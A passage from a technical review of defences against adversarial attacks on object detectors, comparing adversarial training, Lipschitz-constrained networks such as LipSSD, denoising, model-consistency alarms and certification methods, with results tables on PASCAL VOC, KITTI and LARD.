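| Summed loss | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 | 20.3 |
| Worse of the two | 55.3 | 19.6 | 38.1 | 19.6 |
| Class-aware loss | 54.2 | 21.0 | 38.5 | 20.4 |
| RobustDet | 75.4 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 1.0 |

*mAP on PASCAL VOC 2007, in per cent, under 20 PGD steps.*

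RobustDet did slightly worse than a detector with no defence. Li, Chen and Hu found that its discriminator responded only to large changes, so an attack could evade it with several small ones. PGD's step size may explain why the original tests missed this. If an attack starts from the clean image and each step is as large as the 8-level budget, every channel value changes by −8, 0 or +8 levels. Steps of two levels also allow changes of 2, 4 and 6. A discriminator trained on the coarse pattern may not recognise the finer one, in which case the detector applies its clean-image filters to an attacked image. Dong and colleagues had varied the number of steps from 1 to 20, but extra steps don't produce these smaller changes if every step is as large as the budget.

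Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, rebuilt RobustDet's mixed filters in a Faster R-CNN for driving images. Their version scored 6.2 under attack, compared with 0.18 for the ordinary detector, but its clean score fell from 30.2 to 19.8. This differs from the collapse on SSD, but it doesn't support the original claim, because RobustDet was meant to preserve clean accuracy and here it dropped by a third. They say better training settings might improve the results.

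The re-test weakens the case for the other refinements too. Plain training on the summed loss, which Zhang and Wang had found clearly inferior, came within about a point of their selection rule and of class-aware training on every measure. Its poor result in 2019 may have come from that experiment's training setup. Starting from a backbone already trained on adversarial images helped more, raising the plain method to 58.2 on clean images and 25.2 under the classification attack. Choosing the right loss can still help in other detectors, as objectness-based training did for YOLOv4 on KITTI.

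### Limiting how far the scores can move

Adversarial training shows the detector examples of attacks and relies on it to generalise. A Lipschitz constraint instead limits how strongly any change in the input can affect the output. A network g has Lipschitz constant K if, for every image x and every perturbation δ,

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ K × ‖δ‖₂

If a network's Lipschitz constant K is 1, a perturbation with an L2 size of 3 can move its output vector by at most 3. The layers' constants multiply, so 16 layers with a constant of 1 each allow no amplification, while 16 layers with a constant of 2 each allow amplification by a factor of up to 2¹⁶, or 65,536.

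Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, rebuilt SSD on this principle. The Lipschitz constant of a convolution is its largest singular value, the most by which it can stretch any input. Limiting only that value would satisfy the constraint, but directions with small singular values would then fade. A signal halved at each of 16 layers shrinks to about 1/65,000, and its gradient shrinks with it, which makes the network hard to train. LipSSD therefore brings all the singular values close to 1. It arranges the filter weights in a matrix M, scales it, and repeats the update

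M ← 1.5 × M − 0.5 × M Mᵀ M

Each step changes a singular value s to 1.5s − 0.5s³, so 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. LipSSD also replaces the usual activation function with one that sorts values within small groups, which preserves their overall size. It replaces most max-pooling layers with pooling that preserves overall size too.

Three parts of LipSSD fall outside its Lipschitz constraint. One max-pooling layer has overlapping windows, which give it a Lipschitz constant of 3 and so triple the bound for everything after it. The layers that predict box coordinates are unconstrained because it is still unclear how well Lipschitz networks can handle regression. Score thresholding and NMS are unchanged from the ordinary SSD. LipSSD therefore has no robustness guarantee for its final detections, and the evidence for its robustness comes from testing it against attacks.

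The training loss has a temperature setting τ, which controls the balance between accuracy and robustness. The classification loss becomes

L = (1/τ) × CE( τ × scores, true class )

where CE is cross-entropy. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by 2 in raw score. With τ = 1, the network's probability for it is 0.88, so training keeps trying to widen the lead. With τ = 5, the probability is 0.99995, and training turns to boxes that are still wrong. A high τ therefore gives better accuracy with narrow leads, and a low τ gives wider leads at some cost in accuracy. In a network whose scores can only move so far per unit of pixel change, a wider lead takes a larger perturbation to overturn. The setting acts only on the classification loss, but lowering it also improved robustness to the localisation attack, probably through the shared backbone.

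Lébé and colleagues also tested SLipSSD, a scaled version that multiplies each layer's output by a factor that depends on the layer's numbers of inputs and outputs. The scaling loosens the constraint and recovers some clean accuracy.

| Attack | SSD | SLipSSD | LipSSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 78.7 | 65.1 | 56.6 |
| Classification | 1.8 | 7.4 | 16.6 |
| Localisation | 2.6 | 16.4 | 33.2 |
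| DAG | 0.0 | 7.0 | 25.7 |
| TOG, fabrication | 1.9 | 24.1 | 41.4 |
| TOG, vanishing | 2.2 | 19.5 | 37.4 |
| TOG, mislabelling | 1.2 | 40.0 | 52.0 |

*mAP on PASCAL VOC 2007, in per cent, with an L2 budget of 3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.*

LipSSD lost 22 points on clean images, similar to the drop from adversarial training in 2019. Its score of 16.6 under the classification attack can't be compared with Zhang and Wang's 29.1, because a detector could do well under an L2 budget and badly under an L∞ budget, or the reverse. An L2 perturbation of size 3 changes each channel value by only about 1.5 levels if it is spread evenly over a 300 × 300 pixel image, but an attacker can also concentrate it in a few pixels.

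Clean-image scores fell much less on specialised data. On KITTI, which has three classes, LipSSD scored 76.8 on clean images, compared with 79.8 for SSD. Under the classification attack, LipSSD scored 65.3, compared with 22.9 for SSD. SLipSSD's clean score was no lower than SSD's, and it scored 53.8 under attack. On LARD, a set of runway images from flight simulators, LipSSD's clean score was 94.8, within half a point of SSD's, but it scored only 22.4 under the classification attack, compared with 2.6 for SSD.

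These tests used an L2 budget of 1 on images of 1024 × 1024 pixels. Spread evenly, this budget changes each channel value by about 0.14 levels, a tenth of the figure for PASCAL VOC. With a budget of 3 on KITTI, LipSSD still scored 48.9 under the localisation attack, compared with 7.0 for SSD.

The method also worked on FCOS. LipFCOS constrains the backbone, the feature pyramid and the layers that predict classes, but not the final layers for box coordinates and centre-ness. On KITTI, it lowered the clean score from 78.7 to 74.7 and raised the score under the classification attack from 35.1 to 69.0. On LARD, the clean score fell further, from 96.5 to 88.8, but the score under that attack rose from 16.0 to 67.1. Localisation remained weaker on LARD, which fits the decision to leave the box layers unconstrained, but it still scored 37.4 under attack, compared with 2.2 for ordinary FCOS.

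LipSSD takes about twice as long to train as SSD and can't start from the usual pre-trained backbones, which may explain part of its loss of accuracy on PASCAL VOC. It doesn't slow detection, since the trained weights work in ordinary convolutions. Unlike RobustDet, it has no separate module for an attacker to evade. But its designers ran these tests themselves, and RobustDet's record is a good reason to repeat them with other step sizes.

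### A Lipschitz constraint with adversarial training

Lébé and colleagues then applied Zhang and Wang's training method to SSD and SLipSSD. They trained with an L2 budget of 1 and tested with a budget of 5.

| Detector | Clean | Classification | Localisation | DAG | Fabrication | Vanishing | Mislabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLipSSD, no adversarial training | 65.1 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 0.7 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 13.6 |
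| SSD with batch normalisation, adversarially trained | 46.6 | 7.5 | 24.9 | 11.1 | 22.5 | 21.9 | 30.3 |
| SSD without it, adversarially trained | 64.1 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 15.1 | 32.6 | 33.1 | 38.4 |
| SLipSSD, adversarially trained | 61.2 | 13.2 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 36.2 | 34.7 | 53.7 |

*mAP on PASCAL VOC 2007, in per cent.*

The combination did slightly worse than adversarial training alone against the classification and localisation attacks used in training, and better against the four attacks that weren't. The paper's headline gain of up to 15 points was against mislabelling, and the gains against the other three were between 1.6 and 5.2 points. The detector lost 2.9 points on clean images. The four attacks aren't entirely new to the detector, since DAG attacks the class scores and the TOG attacks use parts of the same training loss.

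In the table, SLipSSD without adversarial training and adversarially trained SSD without batch normalisation have nearly equal clean accuracy, at 65.1 and 64.1. The adversarially trained detector scored far higher under every attack, for example 16.8 against 2.7 under the classification attack. At this budget, the scaled Lipschitz version is useful mainly as an addition to adversarial training.

Much of the drop in clean-image performance that earlier papers attributed to adversarial training may have come from the network they used. Removing batch normalisation and changing the optimiser raised the adversarially trained SSD's score on clean images from 46.6 to 64.1 and also made it more robust. Lébé and colleagues used a different kind of budget from the 2019 experiment, so the same change might not help as much there.

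### Cleaning the image before detection

A denoiser is attractive because the detector needs no retraining. In *Autoencoder-Based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2025) put a small autoencoder in front of YOLOv5 to compress and rebuild each image. They trained it on clean images, hoping it would fail to reproduce a perturbation.

Denoising by compression barely helped. On 999 COCO images of vehicles, the perturbation lowered mAP from 28.9 to 16.4, and denoising raised it to 17.0. Denoising raised the score at an IoU threshold of 0.5 from 27.8 to 30.8, but lowered it at 0.75 from 16.8 to 16.0. Compression blurs the edges that a detector needs to place a box precisely.

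The perturbation was also easy to defend against. Song and colleagues used Perlin noise, a smooth artificial texture from computer graphics, and computed no gradients. They didn't test an attacker who knows about the autoencoder. Such an attacker could run PGD through the autoencoder and the detector together, since every operation in the autoencoder has a usable gradient. The experiment is therefore very weak evidence of protection against loss-maximising attacks.

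### Comparing the detector with a second model

A perturbation computed for one network usually causes different errors in another, and a system can use the disagreement as an alarm. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit compared an object detector with an instance segmentation model, which outlines each object as well as naming it. A detection counts as consistent if both models report the same class there, with an IoU above a threshold such as 0.5. The consistency score is the harmonic mean of the two models' shares of consistent detections, which simplifies to

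C = 2 × matches / (detections by the detector + detections by the segmenter)

If the detector reports ten objects, the segmenter reports eight, and seven match, C is 14/18, or 0.78. The system flags the image if C is too low.

They attacked 11 models on 1,000 driving images, using 40 PGD steps and a budget of 16 levels. They measured the alarm by its AUC, the probability that a random clean image gets a higher consistency score than a random attacked one. For pairs of models with similar designs and backbones, the AUC reached 99.9%, even though perturbations transfer best between similar models. The transferred perturbation produced different false boxes in each model, so their outputs disagreed even more than when it failed to transfer.

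Unlike Song and colleagues, they also tested an informed attacker, who raised the losses of both models and added a term rewarding similar raw predictions before NMS.

| Attack | Detector mAP | Segmenter mAP | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| On the detector only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| On both | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| On both, with the similarity term | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

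The informed attack still ruined both models and moved the score nearly halfway back to its clean value. With the similarity term weighted heavily, the AUC fell to 0.95. That is good for an alarm under attack but may not be good enough for a camera, because at 30 frames per second even a 1% false alarm rate means 18 false alarms a minute.

An attack that hides the same object from both models would probably work better. The score counts only what the models report, so an object missing from both outputs creates no disagreement. If both models find ten objects in a clean scene and an attack hides the same pedestrian from each, the other nine still match and C stays at 1. A TOG-style vanishing loss, restricted to one object and applied to both models, would aim for this. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit's informed attack instead raised the models' general losses, which scatters errors across the image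 and makes them easier to notice.

Like a cap on candidate boxes, an alarm doesn't recover missed objects, so the system needs a safe response when the alarm sounds.

### Why guarantees are hard

A test shows only that particular attacks failed, whereas a certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a budget can change the result. The proof has to cover one label for a classifier, but for a detector it has to cover whether each box is still there, where it is and what class it has. The number of boxes also varies, their order has no fixed meaning, and NMS can replace one box with another after a tiny change in score.

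In *Detection as Regression*, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) avoided these problems by treating the whole detector, including NMS, as a black box. Their method, median smoothing, adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, runs the detector on each, and takes the median of every box coordinate. The median is more stable than the mean. If the left edge of a box is at pixel 100 in 90 noisy copies and at pixel 400 in the other ten, the mean is 130 but the median is 100.

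The guarantee comes from the spread of the noisy outputs. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the perturbation has an L2 size below ε, the median under attack must lie between two percentiles of the outputs for the unattacked image:

p_low = Φ( −ε/σ ) and p_high = Φ( ε/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. For example, with ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, these are the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. If the left edge lies between pixels 96 and 105 at those percentiles, no perturbation within the budget can move its median outside that range.

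Chiang and colleagues take the upper and lower limits for each of the box's four sides, check the 16 boxes these limits form, and find the lowest IoU with the true object. The detected box passes if this IoU is above the threshold. They treat the class label as a fifth coordinate, which passes only if its upper and lower limits are equal.

The medians make sense only if the same position in the list refers to the same object in every noisy copy. Chiang and colleagues sort the boxes by score or location, but one extra box near the start of the list pushes all the later ones down a place. They therefore divide the boxes into separate bins by class or by region of the image, so that a dog found in only some copies doesn't shift the positions of the cars. They pad shorter lists with filler values so that all the lists are the same length.

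The smoothing method needs no retraining and was applied to YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN. But it is very slow. According to Lébé and colleagues, one smoothed detection took 2,000 passes through the network, which at SSD300's 46 frames per second would be about 43 seconds per image. The certificate also covers only tiny perturbations. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, an L2 size of 0.36 spread evenly over a 416 × 416 pixel image changes each channel value by about an eighth of an 8-bit level. The certificate applies only to the smoothed detector, not the original, and it holds with high confidence rather than certainty because it rests on random samples.

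Formal verification aims to prove properties of the network itself. A common technique, interval bound propagation, gives each pixel a lower and an upper limit and calculates the resulting limits for every value in every layer. The true values always lie within these limits, but the limits can be wider than necessary. If two features are always equal and range from −1 to 1, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic allows it to be anywhere from −2 to 2. This slack grows with depth. *VerifIoU* (2024) uses such limits to bound the worst-case IoU of detectors that look for a single object, so it doesn't have to match boxes to objects.

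Certifying detectors has required considerable simplification, as work on runway detection shows. Lébé and colleagues describe a 2025 system by Nirala and Sarkar, who trained and certified a modified YOLOv2 under an L∞ budget, again with interval bounds. Its inputs are 128 × 128 pixel runway crops from LARD instead of full camera frames. In *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026) point out that even basic bound propagation may need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory for a YOLO network with a 640 × 640 pixel input.

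Liu and colleagues cover NMS and full-sized YOLO networks by accepting a weaker guarantee. They run the detector on random perturbations within the budget and estimate a range for every raw output. By their formula, about 2,440 samples are enough to say, with 99.9% confidence, that at least 99% of random perturbations stay within that range. An optimisation program then checks NMS for all outputs in the range, looking for a box that always keeps the right class, a high enough score and a good fit to the object. Any rival box that could outrank and delete it must also fit the object well. If such a box exists, the object can't disappear while the outputs stay in the range. If the check fails, the method tests whether the network could plausibly produce the failing output, and narrows the range if it couldn't.

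The 99% refers to random perturbations, not ones an attacker chooses. Random perturbations of the same size as an attacker's can be almost harmless, as the shuffled DAG perturbations were. A detector could therefore pass this kind of verification for sensor noise and still fail under PGD with the same budget.
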